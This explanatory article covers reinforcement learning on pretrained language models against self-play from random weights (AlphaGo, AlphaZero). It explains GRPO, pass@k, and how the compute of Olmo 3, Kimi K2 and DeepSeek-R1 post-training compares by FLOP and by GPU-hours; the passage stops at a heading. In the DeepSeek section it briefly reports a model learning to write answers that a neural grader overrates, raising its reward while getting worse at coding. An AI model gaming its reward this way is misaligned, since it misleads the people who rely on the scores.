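# Reinforcement learning on pretrained models versus training from random weights, and what the compute figures for post-training show

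## How language models are trained and how the work is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages. The first stage starts from random weights and uses trillions of words of text, and each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely, is nearly always a later stage.

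Reinforcement learning can also start from random weights, without pretraining. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. Developers of language models almost always apply reinforcement learning to a network that has already gone through a large pretraining run.

Researchers describe the resulting models as "fine-tuned", "further trained" or "trained from scratch". These phrases refer to where training started, not to how much computing followed. How large that amount appears depends a good deal on the unit used to measure it.

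### From random weights to a finished model

Given the start of a sentence, a network with random weights assigns roughly equal chances to every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). In pretraining, a program feeds the network real text, compares the predicted chances at each position with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights very slightly to give that token a higher chance. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly and contains a great deal of factual knowledge but is often poor at following instructions.

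Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate weights for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the version with 32 billion weights was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The objective was still to predict the next token, so the two later steps are continued pretraining, which many developers call mid-training. The Olmo team counts these steps as part of making the base model, but other developers count the same kind of work as post-training, which can substantially change how much compute is attributed to each stage.

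A developer can also avoid the expense of pretraining by starting from a base model that someone else has published. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained from the open weights of Kimi K2.5.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, except that training usually counts only the model's predictions of the answer, not its predictions of the question. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker one, and pushes the model towards the better answer in each pair. The last stage is reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. Post-training means everything after pretraining.

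Reinforcement learning follows pretraining on trillions of tokens because a model with random weights almost never produces a correct answer to reinforce. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the correct answer is three tokens long, such a model will produce that answer about once in 10^15 attempts. A base model that already solves the task one time in five produces successes to reinforce from the start. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an approach based on experience alone is not yet practical for language because the space of possible outputs is enormous and rewards are at first extremely sparse.

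### One step of reinforcement learning

The model writes several complete attempts, say 16, at a mathematics problem with a known answer. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the 16 together are called a group. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

A program then scores the rollouts. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 system puts the final answer into a standard form, compares it with the reference answer, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs a set of tests. These scores are called verifiable rewards. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so a second language model grades each reply between 0 and 1.

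What matters for training is how each rollout did relative to its group. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use in some variant. It gives each rollout an "advantage". In the simplest variant:

advantage of a rollout = its reward − the average reward of its group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update changes the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push any token's probability. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

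The original GRPO formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This has a large effect when nearly all attempts in a group succeed or nearly all fail. When 1 attempt in 16 is correct, the correct attempt's advantage is 0.94 without the division and about 3.9 with it. Ettinger and colleagues leave the division out because it gives extra weight to questions that are much too hard or too easy.

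If all 16 attempts are correct, the average is 1, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the update multiplies every token's contribution by zero. If all 16 are wrong, the average is 0 and the advantages are again zero. In both cases, generating the solutions still takes the full amount of compute, but the rewards give no direction in which to move the weights.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate p on the task. A group of 16 contains both successes and failures with probability

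1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

At a success rate of 20%, about 97% of groups are mixed. At 0.1%, only 1.6% are, and at 99%, about 15% are. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore learns mainly from tasks that the model can already do some of the time, so here too the amount of usable training signal depends on the quality of the base model.

Developers try to avoid dead groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team tried every task eight times in advance and removed those with more than 62.5% correct answers. During training, the system also discards such groups and draws new ones until the batch is full. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the share of all-correct groups grows as the model improves, so without replacements the effective batch shrinks over the run.

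### Pass@1 and pass@k

Two scores recur in work on reinforcement learning. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average of this over the tasks. In practice researchers draw more attempts than k and estimate from those. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), for instance, uses 256 per problem.

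Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of ten tasks on 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is 81%. If training then makes it solve five of the tasks every time and the other five never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 falls to 50%. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning on real models does something like this or makes new solutions reachable, and a rise in pass@1 alone is not enough to settle the question.

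### Counting the arithmetic

The standard measure of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per weight per token:

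pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × tokens

Here N is the number of parameters (weights) that are active, meaning the model uses them to process a given token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), for example, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token, so N is 32 billion.

Reinforcement learning has two parts. Generating a token takes a forward pass only, at 2N. Training on that token afterwards costs the usual 6N:

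reinforcement-learning FLOP ≈ 2 × N × generated tokens + 6 × N × trained tokens

If every generated token is also a trained one, the total is 8N per token.

Kimi K2's pretraining covered 15.5 trillion tokens. By the first rule, that took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A hypothetical but substantial reinforcement learning run with one million tasks, 16 rollouts per task and 20,000 tokens per rollout would produce 320 billion tokens. At 8N FLOP per token, that would take about 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.8% of the pretraining compute. Matching the pretraining compute would take about 36 million such tasks.

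Different assumptions can change this figure, but by less than a factor of ten. Some setups also run every rollout through a frozen copy of the starting model, to keep the trained one from drifting too far. Shen and colleagues count this as another 2N, which raises the example to 3.4%. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts the compute at 12N, or 4.1% here, for implementations that need one more forward pass. If half the groups are dead and the system drops them before the training pass, the share falls to 1.7%. The choice of base model matters as much. Kimi K2.5 has the same 32 billion active weights but was trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens, so the hypothetical run is about 1.4% of that base's compute.

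Published totals differ in what they include. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6N FLOP per processed token, with no separate term for generation, which would put the example at 2.1%. In the baseline run of *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of language models acting as agents over many turns, generation by contrast made up 89% of the FLOP. That count includes all the text the model processed while producing its rollouts, and the system dropped groups with equal rewards before training. The formula implies that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on, so the 8N rule would badly misjudge the compute of such a run.

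The number of tasks or rollouts is by itself a poor measure of compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and needs no backward pass. Evolution strategies used 90,000 rollouts and GRPO used 19,200, but GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations because each of its tokens required five times as much computation and its rollouts were longer.

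### One run, several shares

FLOP are what the formulas give, but developers more often publish GPU-hours, dollars or days. (A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour, however fully it is used.) Olmo 3 shows how far these can diverge. After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-weight model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Set against everything that went into the base model, that one run looks like this:

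| Unit | Base model | Added reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 47 | 21 | 45% |
| GPU-hours | 1.04 million | 0.11 million | 11% |
| Dollars, at $2 per GPU-hour | $2.1 million | $0.23 million | 11% |
| FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 7 × 10^21 | about 0.7% |
| Training steps | about 690,000 | about 1,800 | 0.3% |

The days and processor counts come from Ettinger and colleagues, and the other rows are derived from them with varying certainty. The FLOP figure for reinforcement learning is a rough estimate. In a run that the team calls broadly representative, a step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. The estimate assumes that the 64 GPUs assigned to training ran at their pretraining speed during those 125 seconds, and that the system generated as many tokens as it trained on. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the ratio would still be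 close to 1%.

Comparing the runs by calendar days is misleading because most of the pretraining ran on 1,024 GPUs and the added run used 224. Comparing them by steps is even more misleading, since one pretraining step on the full cluster processed about 8 million tokens in roughly four seconds, while the rollouts for one reinforcement-learning step took a quarter of an hour.

The gap between 11% and 0.7% comes mainly from generation. In pretraining the text already exists, so a processor can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of positions in parallel. In a rollout the model must generate tokens one at a time, and the processor must fetch the active weights again for each one. Running many rollouts at once lets them share each fetch, but memory limits how many can run. Even with this sharing, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

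In *RollPacker* (2025), which tested a model with 14 billion weights, generation took about 70% of the time in each step and training took 21 to 23%. If all the generated tokens were used in training, the formula implies that generation did a quarter of the arithmetic, so each FLOP of generation occupied the processors for roughly ten times as long as a FLOP of training. Generation took a similar share of the time in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), at 65 to 72%, and in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), at 70 to 80%.

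Uneven answer lengths also waste compute, because if a system waits for a whole batch to finish, the processors with short answers stand idle until the longest one is done. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens against a maximum of about 32,000, and Ettinger and colleagues calculate that waiting for whole batches would have wasted up to 54% of their compute. They avoided this by starting a new rollout whenever one finished. Even so, they used 160 of the 224 GPUs for generation, and the 64 left for training spent three quarters of their time waiting for data.

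GPU-hours therefore depend partly on how good the software is. The Olmo team's first reinforcement learning run on the 7-billion-weight model took about 15 days. With better infrastructure, the team repeated the run in 6 days and got similar performance. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports a similar speedup from using a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks. Generation ran up to 1.77 times as fast, and the accuracy curves were indistinguishable from those without it. Judged by GPU-hours, a developer who trains before such an improvement will seem to have done much more reinforcement learning than one who does the same training after it.

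Dollar costs are proportional to GPU-hours when every hour has the same price and the bills cover the same things, but what the bills cover often differs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, the rent for the whole cluster over 56 days. Post-training took 9 of those days and accounted for 16% of the bill, and much of that went on trying different settings and evaluating the results. Counting only the final training runs would leave those costs out.

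FLOP are the better unit for comparing how much computation went into a set of weights, provided the count includes generation. GPU-hours are closer to what the developer paid. A percentage "of pretraining compute" reported without specifying FLOP or GPU-hours could be off by a factor of ten or more, as the Olmo 3 run shows.

### What "fine-tuning" used to imply

Wolfe recalls that until recently most of the compute for a language model went into pretraining, while post-training used less and adjusted the model's style and behaviour. For some years, readers could therefore safely assume that "fine-tuned" meant a small last step. Models that write out long chains of reasoning changed this, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code kept improving them as developers put more compute into it.

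Fine-tuning a model means training it further from existing weights, for any length of time. The 6N in the formula is the same whether or not the weights were random at the start. "From scratch" means that the developer began with random weights. It doesn't specify the amount of training either, so a model trained from scratch can have had a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards or none.

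Other labels are also used loosely. Kimi K2.5 was built by training Kimi K2 on 15 trillion more tokens, close to the amount used in the original pretraining. Kimi's announcement calls this stage "continued pretraining", while the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls it "joint pre-training".

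## AlphaZero: reinforcement learning from random weights

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned in the same order as today's language models, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, skipped the imitation, started from random weights and became stronger players. They are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can work without pretraining, but they had advantages that most language tasks lack.

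### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of it wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the moves of strong players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs, and the network then predicted 57% of the moves correctly in positions it had not seen.

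The team copied these weights into a second network and had it play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This stage took one day on 50 GPUs, about 5% of the processor time spent on imitation, yet the new network won more than 80% of its games against the one it started from. Training a further network to estimate who was winning took another week.

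The complete program combined these networks with a search through continuations. The search worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than with those from the reinforcement learning network, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Language models can show a similar pattern after reinforcement learning, when pass@1 rises and pass@16 falls.

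AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random weights and had it play against itself. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. They also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human moves. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human moves remained better at predicting them.

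This test compares imitation alone with reinforcement learning alone. Language models are trained with both, so AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from a network that had imitated human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The human starting point may not account for the whole gap, because AlphaGo Master also relied on handcrafted descriptions of the board.

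AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero was general only in how it learned.

### How self-play with tree search works

The network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At the start, when the weights are random, neither output is useful.

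Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one path through a tree of possible continuations, and at every position along the way it picks the move with the highest score:

score of a move = Q + c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and Q is the average value of the positions they led to. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates Q and N for every move on the path. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's evaluation.

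Suppose a position has had 100 visits and c is 1. The network gave one move a probability of 50%. That move has had 80 visits with an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. The network gave another move only 5%, but its one simulation returned a value of 0.30. Its score is 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.55, so the next simulation takes that move. If later simulations also give it a high value, it may end with 480 of the 800 visits, or 60%, up from the network's initial 5%.

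During training, the program picks its actual move at random in proportion to the visits. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities so that it occasionally tries moves it would otherwise ignore. Both sides play like this until the game ends and the rules determine the result. For each position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result (z). It then adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities (p) get closer to π and its value (v) gets closer to z, by reducing

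loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The full formula has one more term, which keeps the weights from growing too large. In the example above, the update would push the neglected move's probability from 5% towards 60%.

The second part of the loss has the same form as the pretraining loss. A language model learns to predict the token that a person wrote, and AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that its own search preferred. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets. These targets are also much more detailed than the reward in GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. AlphaZero's search produces a separate target for each position, even in a game the player loses.

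### Games, hardware and results

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against Stockfish and Elmo, the leading chess and shogi programs, and against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The table also includes the two AlphaGo Zero runs.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Match result |
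|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger), Go | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero |

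The short training times understate how much computation AlphaZero used. It played its training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and trained its network on 64 second-generation TPUs. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

Nearly all of that computation went into playing games. A chess game lasts roughly 80 moves, counting both sides, and each move took 800 simulations, so 44 million games required about 2.8 trillion evaluations by the network. Training used 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions, and each position took about as much arithmetic as three evaluations, so generating the games took around 300 times as much arithmetic as learning from them. For a language model that writes each token once and then trains on it, generation takes a third as much arithmetic as training.

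*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports longer matches under conditions closer to those of a tournament. Of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. In this version, the Go training took 13 days. It had the same 700,000 steps as the nine-hour chess training, so the number of steps is as poor a measure of work here as it is for language models. Thirteen days on 5,000 chips is about 1.6 million chip-hours, more than the Olmo 3 base model took, though on much older chips.

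### Why random players could learn

AlphaZero had the exact rules but no human games to learn from. Its search used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to recognize when a game had ended and who had won. It could therefore explore 800 continuations before choosing a move, which required only computing time. Few real-world tasks have a simulator that is both exact and fast enough to play tens of millions of games.

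The rules of the game also limited AlphaZero's choices. Its network has 4,672 outputs for chess moves, but a typical position has only about 35 legal moves, and the program sets the probability of the rest to zero. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. So even with random weights, AlphaZero plays only legal moves and every game reaches a result.

The result is informative from the first game because the opponent is equally weak. When two random players play Go, one of them wins, so the program has winning and losing positions to compare. In chess, random players often fail to force checkmate, and AlphaZero's training scored overlong games as draws, but some games are still decisive. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay evenly matched. The difficulty of a mathematics problem does not adjust to the model's ability in this way.

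The value estimates probably improve first near the end of the game, where the position best predicts the result, and then in earlier positions. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero mainly tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had a grasp of which groups of stones could survive and how to build territory. Silver and colleagues found that it understood "ladders", a simple capturing sequence, only much later, although people learn them early.

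AlphaZero learned chess and Go despite the large number of possible games. With 35 choices at each of 80 moves, chess has about 10^123 possible sequences, and the same kind of calculation gives about 10^360 for Go. AlphaZero only had to play games in which better moves led to better results somewhat more often than worse ones did, not find one particular sequence.

### Why the method fails on language

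Now suppose that a language model with random weights has to answer a question, and that the reward is 1 for a particular ten-token answer and 0 for anything else. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing that answer is

(1/100,000)^10 = 10^−50

This space of possible answers is far smaller than the space of chess games, but almost every attempt gets a reward of 0. A system that made a trillion attempts per second would need about 10^38 seconds on average to succeed once, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. In GRPO, practically every group would contain only rewards of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

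The assumption of a single correct wording is strict, but relaxing it does not help much. If ten billion different ten-token answers were acceptable, the chance would still be 10^−40. Using characters instead of tokens makes the vocabulary smaller but the answer longer, and a 40-character answer drawn from a set of 30 characters has a probability of about 10^−59.

By contrast, if a base model answers the question correctly once in 100 attempts, the pass@k formula gives about a 15% chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success. If training raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and learning speeds up. Reinforcement learning can therefore begin before the model is good at the task, as long as pretraining has made success common enough to turn up in a batch.

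Partial credit could also solve the problem of rare rewards. If a program scored each of the ten tokens separately, a random model would need about 100,000 attempts to produce the right token at a given position, which is feasible. But a program can only score each token if it already has the right answer, and in that case training the model directly on the answer, as pretraining does, takes much less compute.

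Restricting a model's output, as AlphaZero does by excluding illegal moves, works only for narrow tasks. A model with random weights that can answer a multiple-choice question only with A, B, C or D will be right about a quarter of the time. It is rewarded often, but the rewards don't teach it to write out an argument. No set of rules defines sensible sentences as cleanly as the rules of chess define legal moves.

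Later systems have mostly kept some form of pretraining. DeepSeek put "Zero" in the name of a language model that skipped fine-tuning on worked examples but started from a pretrained base. In later experiments, language models that learned chess were also pretrained before reinforcement learning.

### The case for starting without human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known argument for relying less on human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that human data doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They therefore expect that future systems will have to learn mainly from experience, meaning data the systems generate by acting and observing what happens.

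Human judgment can limit a model as much as human data can. If people score a model's proposals before anyone tries them, the model cannot learn strategies that the scorers fail to recognize as good. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength for a new material. They also worry that models inherit human mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits. More imitation would not have corrected this error, which people overcame by testing their ideas against the world.

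The results in games support part of this argument. AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without training on their games. Silver and Sutton's other main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a program can check every step. It first learned from about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

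AlphaProof trained on a thousand times as much experience as human data, but it still started with human data. Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience will "dwarf" human data could come true even if all models begin with pretraining. Whether to leave out human data altogether is a separate question, and their evidence for doing so comes mainly from games.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the stronger position. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a statement by its investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

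Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company was registered in London in November 2025, that Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind, and that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its processors. By September it had hired six senior people, four of them from DeepMind. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a paper, a model or a benchmark result, so there is no public experiment by which to judge its aim of rediscovering language and science.

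Citing an older result, Huang and Lin write that removing human pretraining raised the Go program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. The AlphaGo Zero paper rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. AlphaGo Master had started from human games, so 1,119 of the 1,446 points were gained with the human data still in place, mostly through a better network and learning algorithm. Leaving out the human data and the handcrafted features accounts for at most the other 327 points, less than a quarter of the improvement, though that is still a large advantage between two very strong players.

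### What would show that language needs no prior

The main objection to Ineffable's plan is that language models need a prior, a starting tendency to produce plausible answers, because without one they almost never earn a reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems did not get from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, while models trained on human data did. Silver and Sutton expect agents with long streams of real-world experience and more flexible rewards to solve open-ended problems too.

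The figure of 10^−50 applies to a model that faces a hard question from the start and gets credit only for a complete answer, so it does not prove Huang and Lin wrong. A designer could begin with tasks so simple that random actions sometimes succeed, and make them harder as the agent improves. Rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations could also help. Huang and Lin seem to have something like this in mind when they write of an agent learning "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds that world would then have to supply much of what pretraining now provides, and a good sequence of tasks might itself contain a lot of human knowledge.

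What counts as human data is not always clear. Silver and Sutton observe that a dog learns entirely from experience, although that experience includes dealing with people. An agent could learn English by talking to people and seeing how they respond. If it instead learned by predicting the text of millions of web pages, that would amount to pretraining. An agent with no contact with human language might invent a language of its own, but it would have no way to learn English.

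A convincing counterexample would be an agent that starts from random weights, never trains on a corpus of human text or on the judgments of a model trained on one, and still matches pretrained models on a broad range of unfamiliar problems. Writing programs to new specifications would be a good test, provided the agent could learn to read the specifications through interaction. Its training would also have to use an affordable amount of compute.

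A smaller experiment could be informative much sooner. Researchers could train a system like AlphaProof without the 100,000 human proofs, giving it only the axioms, the proof checker and problems that it generates itself. Formal proofs have exact rules, as chess does, but without an equally matched opponent, nothing guarantees a success for the system to learn from. If the system still matched AlphaProof, it would show that a learner can find rare rewards without human examples in at least one field outside games. It would not show whether the approach works where no program can check the answer.

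## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. In post-training, the model had no worked solutions to imitate, and simple programs computed its rewards. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not start from random weights. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a fully pretrained model. Because there was no other training stage in between, R1-Zero shows clearly what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Researchers have since argued about whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

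### What "Zero" left out

V3-Base has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6N rule. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions would normally come next, but Guo, Yang and colleagues skipped it for R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025, also published in Nature). They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, because written solutions tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that led to the answer.

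The base model had still been trained on plenty of human reasoning. Its training text came from web pages and e-books and contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which they had not deliberately included. They think this training text enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. "Zero" therefore refers to the number of supervised reasoning examples after pretraining.

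### Rewards, training and longer answers

Each question came with a fixed instruction to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model received a verifiable reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks, because during a long training run the model can learn to write answers that such a grader overrates. They later saw this happen with a network that scored helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

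DeepSeek used the original form of GRPO, which includes the division by the standard deviation. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting from a frozen reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from V3-Base over the whole run.

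The best-known result is on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The starting rate was high enough for GRPO to work well, because on a task that the model solves 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 answers contain both right and wrong ones.

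The answers also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The likely reason is that attempts in which the model rechecked its work were right more often, so training made rechecking more common. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

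Some of this came from a change DeepSeek made during training rather than from the model's own trial and error. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that both accuracy and answer length jumped as a result.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. On a test of following instructions, it met all the requirements of only 46.6% of prompts. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in several stages.

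The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten solutions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 non-reasoning examples, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1, which scored 83.3% on the instruction-following test.

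R1 learned from text generated by R1-Zero and by the model from the first round of reinforcement learning, but it did not start from their weights, because the second fine-tuning started from V3-Base again. Counting only the training steps between V3-Base and R1's final weights would therefore miss most of the reinforcement learning that contributed to R1.

The scores of the intermediate models show how few examples were needed to pass this knowledge on. After the first fine-tuning, on a few thousand examples, the model already scored 59.0% on AIME, whereas R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to discover this way of reasoning. R1 finished at 79.8%, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero. It did worse than R1-Zero on problems from the Chinese high-school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The supervised examples mainly made the model's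 answers more readable and the model more broadly useful.

### The cost next to V3's pretraining

DeepSeek reported the compute for both stages in hours on Nvidia's H800 processors and calculated the cost of each at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 figures from Guo and colleagues.

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of the base model's GPU-hours |
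|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, including extension to long texts | 2,783,000 | $5.57 million | 100% |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| R1, including R1-Zero and the making of data | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

Excluding the 119,000 GPU-hours of training on long texts from the base total raises the shares for R1-Zero and R1 slightly, to 3.8% and 5.5%. R1-Zero used about twenty times as many GPU-hours as all of V3's post-training, but still a small fraction of the base model's total.

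V3's 0.2% is misleadingly low because V3 learned to reason during post-training from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours do not include training that model. Both sets of figures also leave out experiments. For instance, Guo and colleagues first tried their method on a model with 30 billion weights, which does not appear in their table.

The share is smaller still when measured in FLOP. The description of answers running to thousands of tokens suggests a rough guess of 8,000 tokens per rollout on average. If that is right, R1-Zero's run generated about 43 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, which includes the pass through the reference model, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of pretraining. The formula ignores the extra computation for attention over long texts, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. As with Olmo 3, the share in GPU-hours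 is several times the share in FLOP.

### How the share grew

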